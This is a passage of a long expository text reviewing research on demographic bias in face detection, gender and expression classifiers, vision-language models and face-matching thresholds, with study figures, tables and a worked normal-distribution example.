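If this account is right, a cascade should miss darker-skinned people mainly in pictures taken without careful lighting. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) came close to testing that prediction in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, although they had set out to check two kiosks that photograph travellers so that a computer can identify them. Both kiosks were already in limited use, and their operators were preparing a wider release.

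The researchers recruited 624 volunteers and had each use System A and then System B. They measured skin lightness at both temples with a calibrated instrument rather than estimating it from photographs. A kiosk failed if it took no picture or if the picture did not pass the kiosk's own quality check.

System A failed for 2 people (0.32%) and System B for 44 (7.05%). System A had captured 43 of those 44 without trouble. Everyone used System A first, which is a weakness in the design, but any practice effect should have favored System B.

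System B's failures were very uneven:

| Volunteers | Failure rate | Compared with | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest band of skin lightness | 17.74% | Band with the fewest failures, near the light end | 0.00% |
| Black | 9.40% | White | 4.02% |
| Men | 9.59% | Women | 4.82% |
| Over 60 | 11.31% | Aged 31 to 45 | 4.40% |
| With a head covering | 24.05% | Without | 4.59% |
| With glasses | 15.38% | Without | 3.26% |

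These characteristics overlap. Older people wear glasses more often, for example, and men tend to be taller. Cook and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the contribution of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. They began with seven characteristics and kept those that improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. For a failure probability p, the result was

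ln(p/(1 − p)) = −4.23 − 0.63 × skin lightness + 1.90 × head covering + 1.92 × glasses + 0.52 × age

Here skin lightness and age are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the other two variables are either 1 or 0. For someone of average age with a bare head and no glasses, the model predicts that System B's failure rate is 8.03% for the darkest skin among the volunteers and 0.45% for the lightest.

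The final model did not include race, sex or height. Once skin lightness was in the model, self-reported race added too little to be worth including. This is consistent with an explanation based on the camera, since the light that reaches the sensor depends on a person's skin and not on how they describe themselves. However, the comparison slightly favoured skin lightness, which was measured precisely, while race was grouped into only three categories (Black, white and other) because some groups were too small to analyse separately.

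System B found faces with OpenCV's Haar cascade, together with a second cascade for eyes. To find out whether the detector was to blame, the researchers ran three freely available detectors on the 622 pictures from System A. They also ran them on enrolment photographs of all 624 volunteers, taken in controlled conditions. The table gives the share of faces that each detector missed:

| Detector | System A's pictures | Enrolment photographs |
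|---|---|---|
| OpenCV's Haar cascade | 8.36% | 0.32% |
| Dlib's gradient histograms | 4.02% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% |

On the better kiosk's pictures, the cascade failed about as often as System B had, but its failures depended even more strongly on skin tone. The modelled failure rate was 0.28% for the lightest skin, 1.8% for average skin and 24.34% for the darkest. Each standard deviation towards darker skin multiplied the odds of a miss by about 2.7.

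The 24.34% is an estimate for the single darkest skin measurement, not the failure rate of any actual group. Its standard error is 8 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be 10% or 40%. It is much more certain that darker skin raises the failure rate, because the estimated effect is about six times its standard error.

The cascade missed only 2 of the 624 enrolment photographs, which showed the same people as the kiosk pictures. So it can detect dark-skinned faces, and something about the kiosk pictures prevented it from doing so. For enrolment, volunteers stood straight in front of a grey background, with a neutral expression and without glasses or hats. Because these conditions changed along with the lighting, the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the light.

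The neural detector found all 622 faces, including the 52 that the cascade missed, so the pictures evidently showed enough of each face for a better method to detect it. The network isn't recent, as its files date from 2018 at the latest. Developers keep using cascades largely because popular libraries and tutorials include them. With no misses in 622 pictures, the neural detector's true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. The pictures also came from a kiosk whose own detector had already worked well on these people.

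Dlib's detector was affected more by height than by skin tone. Its modelled failure rate rose from 0.32% for the lightest skin to 5.91% for the darkest, a much smaller range than the cascade's, but from 0.02% for the shortest volunteer to 22.80% for the tallest. This is probably because a tall person's face appears tilted to a camera below it and no longer fits the detector's fixed sketch of edges. Since men are taller on average, a detector like this could miss more men than women without responding to any sign of gender.

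### Neural detectors and the faces in WIDER FACE

A kiosk is an easy setting for face detection because one cooperative adult stands on a mark. In more varied pictures, neural detectors have also missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people. *Ethics of AI* reports higher error rates for Black men and Black women in tests of several such detectors.

Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems*, looked for the gap in WIDER FACE. Most face collections with demographic labels are built from a detector's output, so they leave out faces that detectors miss. WIDER FACE includes such faces. The researchers had three annotators label each of about 37,000 faces in the dataset by perceived gender, age group and skin tone.

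Researchers tested RetinaFace, a widely used neural face detector, in a small version for phones and a larger one. The small version detected darker-skinned faces less often than lighter-skinned ones. The standard deviation of recall (the share of faces detected) across skin tones was 1.31 percentage points for the small version and 0.96 for the larger one, which was also more accurate overall.

Darker skin tones were scarcer in the training data, which may explain why the detector missed more of those faces. Scarcity doesn't explain the results for age, though. Under-18s were scarcer than other age groups, but the detector found them best. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because many pictures of children are clear portraits with the face in the centre.

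In June 2026 Moussi and colleagues tested the scarcity explanation more directly. WIDER-FAIR, their labelled subset of WIDER FACE, is 70.9% white, 10.3% Asian, 10.1% Black and 8.7% Indian. A YOLOv5 detector trained on all the groups found Asian and Indian faces slightly more often than white ones, and only Black faces had clearly lower recall. If scarcity determined recall, it would be about equally low for all three smaller groups.

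The researchers then retrained the detector several times, leaving one group out each time and keeping the number of training pictures the same. Recall on the unchanged test set was:

| Group left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 |
| Black | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| Indian | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 |

A detector trained without any Asian faces still found 92.0% of them, and one trained without any Indian faces found 92.0% of those. Both had trained on Black faces, but neither found more than 86.5% of them. The number of training examples alone therefore can't explain the difference.

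The number of examples still matters for Black faces. Leaving them out of the training set lowered the detector's recall on them by 2 to 3 points compared with the other two runs, and widened the gap with white faces from 3–4 points to 6.5. The standard deviation between groups rose from 0.024 with all groups in training to 0.033 without Black faces.

Moussi and colleagues tried to rule out harder pictures as the cause. They removed images with extremely blurred, hidden or tiny faces, and gave every group in the test set the same mix of the remaining difficulties. But Mittal and colleagues report that WIDER FACE records lighting only as "normal" or "extreme". Two faces with "normal" lighting can differ greatly in contrast, so the same problem as at the kiosks could remain after the matching.

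Another limitation is that the labels rest on one annotator's perception. When the annotator marked a face as undetermined, the researchers discarded the whole picture. This may have removed some of the darkest pictures, so the real gap could be larger. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and a half-point difference between two figures probably means little.

A label based on apparent skin tone depends on the picture's exposure as well as the person's skin, which is partly why the researchers labelled ethnicity instead. For example, two photographs of Barack Obama in the collection show noticeably different skin tones because of the light. Only a measurement like the one in the kiosk test avoids this problem.

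Dark skin is scarce in newer datasets too. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to sort the faces in several widely used datasets into ten skin tones, and found that none had a significant number in the five darkest. Even the datasets designed for fairness tests mostly covered the middle tones. The classifier estimated skin tone from pictures, so bad exposure could have shifted some of the results.

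### Noise and dim light

Real pictures are often blurred, grainy or badly compressed. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested whether such damage affects some groups more than others. They took 66,662 pictures from four collections and made 75 damaged copies of each, using 15 kinds of damage (such as blur, snow and pixelation) at five strengths. They then ran three commercial detectors (from Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three academic ones on the resulting five million pictures.

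The researchers compared each detector's output on the damaged picture with its output on the clean one. This measures how stable a detector is, not how accurate. Faces that the detector had already missed in the clean picture did not count as lost, so the comparison leaves out the failures that cameras and training data cause in ordinary pictures.

Only one of the collections, Facebook's Casual Conversations, had labels for skin type and lighting. For all six detectors, damage to its pictures changed the output more for darker-skinned people. The effect was small, with odds ratios of at most about 1.1. Age had a larger effect. In every collection and for every detector, damage changed the output more for the oldest people than for the middle-aged. The commercial detectors were no fairer overall than the academic ones.

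Damage also had more effect on dimly lit pictures with five of the six detectors. But the gap between skin types, which was clear in bright pictures, disappeared in dim ones. This doesn't fit well with an explanation based on exposure, which would predict the widest gap in poor light. Perhaps dim light reduces everybody's contrast so much that skin type makes little further difference. Or the detectors may have already missed many dark-skinned faces in the undamaged dim pictures, which would exclude them from the comparison. The study's design can't distinguish between these possibilities.

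A good neural detector may work well even in poor light. In the test by Mittal and colleagues, MTCNN found 64% of normally lit faces and 44% of dimly lit ones, and BlazeFace, a small Google model for phones, found 49% and 32%. DSFD, the most accurate of the four, found 92% of each group. Only 25 of the faces were dimly lit, so these figures are rough, but they agree with the kiosk test, where the cascade failed on pictures that the neural network handled without difficulty.

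### Do detectors miss more men or more women?

Studies agree fairly well about dark skin and disagree about gender. Menezes, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Face Detection*, tested five accurate detectors on 550,000 video frames. All five had a high risk of missing women, and four of the five were most likely to miss people with dark skin. Most other results point the other way on gender:

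| Study | What it counted | Who did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Menezes and colleagues | Missed faces in video frames | Women, with all five detectors |
| Mittal and colleagues | Missed faces in pictures from the Web | Men, with all four detectors |
| Dooley and colleagues | Changes in output after damage | Men, in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and collection |
| Moussi and colleagues | Missed faces in WIDER FACE pictures | Men (73.0% found, against 76.0% of women) |
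| Cook and colleagues | Failures at System B | Men (9.59%, against 4.82% of women) |

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Menezes and colleagues also used the Casual Conversations videos, but counted faces the detector missed in ordinary frames. A detector could miss more women in clean pictures and still be less stable for the men it finds. Their 550,000 frames show only about 365 people, so a few women whose faces are hard to detect could greatly affect the results.

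The rules for scoring a box matter as well. Mittal and colleagues found that their four detectors located women's faces 5 to 13 percentage points more often than men's. They required an overlap of at least 0.5 between the predicted box and the annotator's, where

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box

If the annotator draws a loose box of 10 by 10 pixels and the detector draws a tight one of 7 by 7 inside it, the overlap is 49/100, and a good detection counts as a miss. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they found that the two best detectors had done well on the faces. Some of the recorded misses were small male faces with loose boxes. The test was also small. DSFD's gap, calculated from the percentages, was 11 missed men out of 169 and one missed woman out of 117.

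Even when a detector finds every face, badly placed boxes can add to the errors of the program that uses them. Yang and colleagues ran a face attribute classifier on CelebA, once with carefully aligned faces and once with boxes from an automatic detector. The classifier was less accurate with the detector's boxes, and the gap between women and men grew.

At the kiosk, the gap between men and women may have come from other differences between them, since sex added too little to stay in the statistical model alongside skin lightness, head coverings, glasses and age. Scarcity in the training data doesn't explain the gap in WIDER-FAIR. Even after Moussi and colleagues removed all women from the training set, the detector found 74.5% of women and 73.1% of men. The evidence doesn't show which gender detectors miss more in general, and the answer seems to depend on the pictures and the scoring.

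### Which failures are spurious correlations

The cascade misses faces at the kiosk when the picture no longer clearly shows that the eyes are darker than the cheeks. That difference is a real feature of faces, so the cascade is right to use it, and these failures don't come from a spurious correlation. If the cascade had learned to treat dark skin as evidence against a face, it should have missed many of the same people in their enrolment photographs. Dlib's trouble with tall people also has another cause, which is that it fails to recognise real faces from an unfamiliar angle, whatever group the person belongs to.

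Head coverings are a less clear case. Viola and Jones got slightly better results when their training pictures included more of the head, and they supposed that the hairline and the outline of the chin and cheeks helped. A detector should find a face whether or not the hair is visible. If it relies on a hairline because most training faces have a visible one, it is using a spurious correlation that would work against people who cover their hair for religious reasons. With the cascade, a head covering raised the modelled failure rate from 1.8% to 7.3%. But Cook and colleagues counted anything that obstructed the head, and a hat can also shade the eyes or hide the forehead, so we can't tell from their result which of these mattered.

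Hair might also explain why noise affected men more. Dooley and colleagues suggest that women's hair makes the whole head take up more of the picture, but they had no data on head size and could not check. If they are right, a detector may use the area around a face to help detect it in a noisy image.

It is still unclear why neural detectors miss dark-skinned faces more often. The scarcity of these faces in training data accounts for some of the gap in WIDER-FAIR, and low contrast may account for more. Scarcity could also create a spurious correlation, because a detector learns from patches of background as well as from faces. If most of the faces in its training set are light, a light oval is better evidence of a face than a dark one, since the dark ovals are more often something else. The detector can learn this correlation without any labels for skin tone.

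A counterfactual test could separate the two explanations by changing the skin tone in a picture while keeping the contrast between facial features fixed, but none of these studies ran one. The result would matter in practice because adding more dark-skinned faces to the training data should weaken a spurious link between lightness and faces, but it can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

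## How classifiers of gender and expression use skin, hair and make-up

Once a detector has found a face, a face attribute classifier can label it with a gender or an expression. An audit found that three commercial gender classifiers made most of their mistakes on dark-skinned women. To explain this result, researchers ran the counterfactual test that the detection studies lacked, changing the skin tone in a picture while leaving the rest of the face alone.

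### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first measured the skin type and gender of the people in two existing benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience, so a classifier could mislabel all of them and still score 95.6% on IJB-A.

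The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and most people in the African countries have much darker skin than most people in the Nordic ones. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to estimate the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The gender labels came from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this new benchmark.

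In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group that received the wrong label:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
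| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but the figures only add up as shares of each group.)

Testing gender and skin type separately would have hidden the highest error rates. No error rate would have exceeded 21.3% by gender alone or 22.4% by skin type alone, because each average combines darker-skinned women with people whom the classifiers labelled much more accurately. Face++ mislabelled only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, about the same as for lighter-skinned men, but its 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people overall would have made it seem less accurate for those men than it was.

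The mix of people in a benchmark matters just as much. If IBM's classifier had made mistakes at these rates on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

Poor photographs don't explain the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and showed people of many skin tones. In this group, Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the men or lighter-skinned women, though there were only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

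The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the audit found a disparity in error rates but did not show its cause. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that skin tone might not be fully responsible, since darker skin could go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. The companies substantially reduced the gaps after the audit.

### Changing only the skin

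Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tested that possibility in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. Most of them worked at IBM, one of the audited companies. They rebuilt the benchmark as closely as they could, with 1,204 portraits, and ran IBM's classifier as it stood in August 2018. It now correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

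They then lightened the darker-skinned women and darkened the lighter-skinned ones. Nearly all the variation in skin tone was in brightness rather than colour, so they changed only the brightness. One method shifted it by a fixed amount, and the other remapped it to match another person's skin, which looked more realistic. The classifier gave each picture a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male), with the cut-off at 0.5.

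Changing skin tone barely affected most scores. Lightening the skin changed 86.6% of the darker-skinned women's scores by no more than 0.1 with the simple method, and 76.6% with the realistic one. It corrected the label for 5 of the 212 women with the simple method and 9 with the realistic one. Darkening the skin caused the classifier to mislabel at most 2 of 296 lighter-skinned women.

Muthukumar and colleagues slightly overstated their conclusion that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. Lightening the skin with the realistic method lowered the average score by about 0.04, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and corrected nine errors, roughly a quarter of the classifier's mistakes on darker-skinned women. Without those nine errors, the error rate would still be above 10%, compared with 1.5% for lighter-skinned women, so most of the gap must have another source.

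### Hair, lips and cheeks

Looking through the mistakes, the researchers noticed that 29 of the 33 darker-skinned women whom the classifier had taken for men had short hair. They sorted all the women by hair length:

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Short hair lowered accuracy for both groups, and more of the darker-skinned women had it, which explains part of the gap. On these figures, accuracy is about 80% for darker-skinned women and 95% for lighter-skinned women. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had short hair instead of 72%, their accuracy would rise to about 84%, closing 4 of the 15 points. The rest of the gap is between women with hair of similar length. This estimate is rough because the paper's overall accuracies are about three points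 higher than the table implies.

As a further check, Muthukumar and colleagues cropped the pictures so that no hair was visible and trained new classifiers to label them. Depending on the classifier, accuracy was 66% to 82% for darker-skinned women and 81% to 98% for lighter-skinned women. The researchers took this as evidence that hair was not the cause of the gap. The result shows that a gap can arise without hair. It does not show that IBM's classifier ignored hair when it was visible, because the new classifiers were trained without hair and had to rely on other features.

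To find out what else might matter, the researchers built their own network and searched each portrait for the smallest set of features that would still produce the same label. For women, these were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, with the lips appearing pink or red. For men, they were the nose and forehead. The network was trained on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, and celebrities wear more make-up in pictures than most people do. It may therefore have learned to use make-up to identify women, just as hair-color classifiers learned to use gender to predict blond hair.

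Muthukumar and colleagues also suggest that cheekbones and lips differ between women of African and European descent, so a program trained mostly on European faces would learn the wrong shapes. They didn't test this by altering lips or cheeks, and the network they examined was not the one IBM sold.

### Synthetic faces that differ in one trait

In 2018, it was hard to change someone's hair convincingly in a photograph. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by using synthetic faces. They made the faces with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Moving the numbers in one direction lengthens the hair, and moving them in another darkens the skin.

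The researchers, from MIT, Caltech and Amazon, built their test in four steps:

1. They generated 5,000 faces, had people rate traits such as hair length and skin tone, and fitted a linear model to find the direction for each trait.
2. They adjusted the directions so that changing one trait would disturb the others less. Before this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
3. They produced 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set combined two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders, and otherwise showed much the same face.
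4. They had five people rate each trait of each new picture. If a classifier disagreed with the raters about gender, they counted an error, since a synthetic face has no gender apart from how people see it.

The researchers removed pictures of children, faces that looked fake and faces with ambiguous traits, which left 5,335 pictures. They used these to test two standard networks they had trained themselves, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a collection with a more even racial mix.

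On real portraits of parliamentarians, both networks did worst on darker-skinned women, as in *Gender Shades*. On the synthetic faces, skin tone had no consistent effect. In a logistic regression that predicted errors from all the traits together, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all mattered, while skin tone was negligible. Short hair raised the error rate for women but made little difference for men.

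Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the classifiers predict gender partly from hair length. In the parliamentary portraits, dark-skinned women more often have short hair, so a bias against short-haired women looks like a bias against dark-skinned ones. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also identifies hairstyle as a main reason why gender classifiers do worse on women.

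### How far the experiments agree

Both teams changed skin tone directly and found that it had little effect. This is fairly strong evidence, since they used different methods and three different classifiers, but it applies only to clear, well-lit pictures. Skin tone can still matter when a camera underexposes dark skin and loses facial detail.

The teams disagree about hair partly because they asked different questions. Cropping hair out of the images tests whether the gap remains without it, while lengthening hair tests whether a classifier uses it when it is visible. A classifier could use hair and still do badly on darker-skinned women for another reason. The teams also evidently defined short hair differently. Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46% of the lighter-skinned women as short-haired, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues report almost none among the same parliamentarians. The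 choice of cutoff affects how much of the gap hair seems to explain.

The synthetic test has weaknesses that could hide a real effect. When the generator turned a dark-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings. If a classifier treats earrings as a sign of a woman, they would help it classify dark-skinned women, the group it is expected to get wrong. The generator also often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair didn't lead to more mistakes about men. Its training pictures showed mostly white people, and newer generators may share this limitation. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) found that over 96% of the people two commercial generators drew from neutral prompts were white.

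Face shape also remains a plausible explanation, which neither team tested directly. Within each set, the skin darkens while the face stays much the same. If classifiers fail on facial structures that are more common among African women, this design won't reveal it, because darkening the skin of a light-skinned face doesn't change its structure.

On this evidence, part of the gap in *Gender Shades* probably came from a spurious correlation between gender and hair or make-up, not skin. Long hair and make-up go with the label "woman" in the training pictures, so women without them are the conflicting group. More of the darker-skinned women parliamentarians had short hair, so more of the errors fell on them. Adding pictures of dark-skinned women would do little about this cause if most of them had long hair and lipstick. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding pictures of short-haired women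 and long-haired men of every skin tone.

### Whether gender belongs in the label at all

Some critics object to these classifiers however accurate they are. Buolamwini and Gebru call the choice between "female" and "male" reductionist because it leaves out transgender people and much else about gender. They also point out that the companies never explained whether the labels meant sex or gender identity. Muthukumar and colleagues call the binary task flawed, especially for people who are neither men nor women.

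A gender classifier that matched observers perfectly would still be wrong about everyone whose gender observers misjudge. The programs could be defended as predicting only how a person looks to others, and Balakrishnan and colleagues define their own labels as a casual observer's impression. That definition works for research, but a customer who receives the label "male" may well treat it as a fact about the person.

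Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in 2020. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the features of its face service that inferred gender and emotional state.

### When the label is an opinion

Besides hair colour and smiles, CelebA's annotators also marked whether each person was "attractive". That label is an opinion with no correct answer, so a researcher can't check it by looking at the picture again, as they could with a disputed hair colour.

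In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) compared the label "attractive" with skin tone in 84,602 pictures of women. They estimated skin tone with software designed to approximate a measuring instrument, so the estimates didn't depend on how annotators saw race. On average, the darker a woman's skin, the less often annotators had labelled her "attractive". A network trained on these labels repeated the pattern on pictures not used in its training. For the darkest skin, below 43 on a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the gap from the average was wider in the network's predictions than in the annotators' labels.

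The pictures may also differ in age, lighting or make-up, so the comparison doesn't measure how much skin tone alone affected the annotators' ratings. A more controlled test would ask people to rate the same face with different skin tones. The evidence for amplification is clearer, because it comes from comparing the network's outputs with its training labels for the same women.

Shilova and colleagues then adjusted the scores separately for groups with different skin tones. Their measure of dependence between skin tone and prediction fell from 0.126 to 0.039, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 78.1%. Accuracy here means agreement with the annotators, so if their labels are biased, a fairer program will score lower.

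### Smiling faces scored as angry

Expression is less subjective than beauty, but people still have to judge it. Two annotators agreed on only 60.7% of the test pictures in AffectNet, a large dataset for training expression classifiers, according to *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment*. With this much disagreement, stereotypes, such as the one that Black people are angry, can easily influence the labels.

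Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, tested two commercial programs for that stereotype, using official portraits of professional basketball players. The men in them are similar in age, build and clothing, and all face the camera. According to The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, across 400 pictures Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and Microsoft's program scored them as three times as contemptuous.

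Face++ gave the basketball players Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, nearly the same score for smiling (48.7 and 48.1 out of 100). But it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry.

Face++ scored Black players as angrier however much they smiled. Microsoft's program scored Black players as more contemptuous mainly when their expression was ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as the smile widened. Microsoft's pattern resembles that of a classifier that relies on group averages when a picture is ambiguous, as the hair-colour classifier did with gender. However, players with equal smiles may still differ in other ways, such as how they hold their brows. Ruling this out would require pictures that differ only in apparent race.

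Later tests have found similar problems in other programs, and for more groups. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, examined two research models, one trained on AffectNet and one on a similar collection called RAF-DB. They ran both on FairFace and took a sample of 2,650 predictions, spread across seven observed races. Then they checked how many of the people whom the models called angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were in fact smiling or had a neutral face:

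| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

Smiling or neutral faces accounted for 84% of the negative readings of Black faces, compared with 56% for white faces. The difference in neutral faces was statistically significant for every group, but the difference in smiles was not significant for Latino or Middle Eastern faces.

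These percentages are not false positive rates, and they could mislead. If a program misreads 5% of smiles in every group, smiles will still make up a larger share of the negative readings in a group that smiles more in its photographs. To rule this out, one would need to know how many people in each group were smiling.

A shortage of dark-skinned faces may be part of the cause, since only 4% of the training pictures that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin. Biased labels are the other possible cause, but the sample had too few dark-skinned faces to test whether annotators had judged them more harshly. *Masking our emotions*, an experiment with actors' faces, gives reason not to assume they had. Participants wrongly saw anger more often in white actors than in Black ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. However, the actors posed textbook expressions,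 which leave less room for interpretation than everyday photographs.

Disagreement among annotators can't explain every gap in accuracy. *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* reports a test using only pictures on which all the human raters agreed. FaceReader, a commercial program, correctly classified the expression on every white face but on only 85% of East Asian faces. DeepFace, a free program, was correct for 87% of white faces and 71% of East Asian faces. The white and East Asian faces came from different collections, so differences in photography may explain some of the gap.

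Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared seven models on four expression datasets, all demographically skewed, most of all by race. Two newer models, ViT and CLIP, were often at least as accurate as the others but had the highest overall bias. Two older ones, ResNet and XceptionNet, had the lowest.

Image generators also link emotion to demographic traits. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared faces that eight generators produced for six emotions with neutral faces. The emotion changed the mix of race, age, gender or attractiveness in 180 of 192 comparisons. Race and attractiveness shifted most and gender least. Developers who train expression classifiers on such images may build in a correlation between emotion and race before annotators label any faces.

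### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in text, so a developer can use one as a gender or expression classifier without training it for the task. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models that anyone can download. The models reported gender accurately when it was clearly visible. To remove the usual cues, the researchers then generated pictures of people at work with their faces hidden, 60 for each of 15 occupations, and discarded any that showed a sign of gender.

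Asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender, and the fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did. Asked to guess "male" or "female", all four mostly chose "male":

| Occupation | Women among US workers | Pictures labelled "male", lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 58–88% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
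| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |

The models seem to treat "male" as the default. If they had relied only on the link between gender and occupation, they would have labeled most hairdressers and babysitters as women. When one model was required to explain its guess about a florist, its explanation included the fact that flower shops are typically associated with women, but its answer was still "male".

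The pictures have no right answer, so these answers are not errors in the usual sense. The prompt also forced the models to guess, which they otherwise tended to avoid. The models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so larger current ones may behave differently.

The researchers also measured whether the models' internal representation of each part of a picture was closer to words such as "father" or to words such as "mother". For some occupations, including babysitter, the representation was closer to the female words even though the model answered "male". Changing the clothes from blue to pink made the representation lean much less towards male. Clothing colour therefore affects how these models represent gender internally, much as hair length and make-up affected the older classifiers' labels, but a change in the representation does not necessarily change the answer.

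## Why one matching threshold gives groups different error rates

A gender classifier can learn to use hair because long hair correlates with one of its labels. Face matching has no such label, because a matcher only decides whether two pictures show the same person. Yet matchers mistake two strangers for the same person much more often in some groups than in others, even in good photographs. The error rates differ because the groups' similarity scores are distributed differently relative to the threshold.

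A face matcher converts each face into a vector, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. Algorithms use different scales, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing which algorithm produced it. In a talk, NIST's Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm scored the pair 6,803.72 and another scored it 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. Whoever runs the system picks the threshold a score must reach to count as a match.

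Training moves pictures of the same person closer together and pictures of different people further apart, but only for people in the training set. If few of them belong to a particular group, the network gets little training in telling that group's members apart, so it may place pictures of different members close together.

### A small shift and a large ratio

Suppose that the scores of stranger pairs follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, in two invented groups. The mean is 0.10 in group A and 0.15 in group B, and the standard deviation is 0.10 in both. For a threshold t, the false match rate (the share of stranger pairs that the matcher accepts) is

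FMR(g) = 1 − Φ((t − mean of g) ÷ standard deviation of g)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution lying below z standard deviations above its mean. A threshold of 0.50 is 4 standard deviations above the mean for group A and 3.5 above it for group B. Two pictures of the same person score 0.75 on average in both groups, again with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Threshold | False matches per 100,000 pairs, A | False matches per 100,000 pairs, B | B ÷ A | Same-person pairs missed |
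|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 135 | 621 | 4.6 | 0.02% |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 23 | 7.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.55 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 2.3% |

The two groups' score distributions for pairs of strangers overlap by 80%, so most pairs in group B score much like pairs in group A. But the threshold is far out in the tail, where the curve falls so steeply that a shift of half a standard deviation changes the number of false matches sevenfold. At a threshold of 0.50, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations would produce ten times as many false matches, and a shift of about 1.3 would produce a hundred times as many. Raising the threshold reduces false matches in both groups, but it widens the ratio between their false match rates and makes the matcher miss more genuine pairs.

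This error disparity involves no spurious correlation. The matcher is worse at telling members of group B apart at the chosen threshold, but it doesn't use group membership as evidence for or against a match.

### NIST's tests

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) measured the effect by running nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The images included mugshots, visa and immigration photographs, and border pictures. In one-to-one matching, false match rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times the rates for white faces, depending on the algorithm. In the normal-distribution example, modest shifts between groups' score distributions are enough to produce ratios like these.

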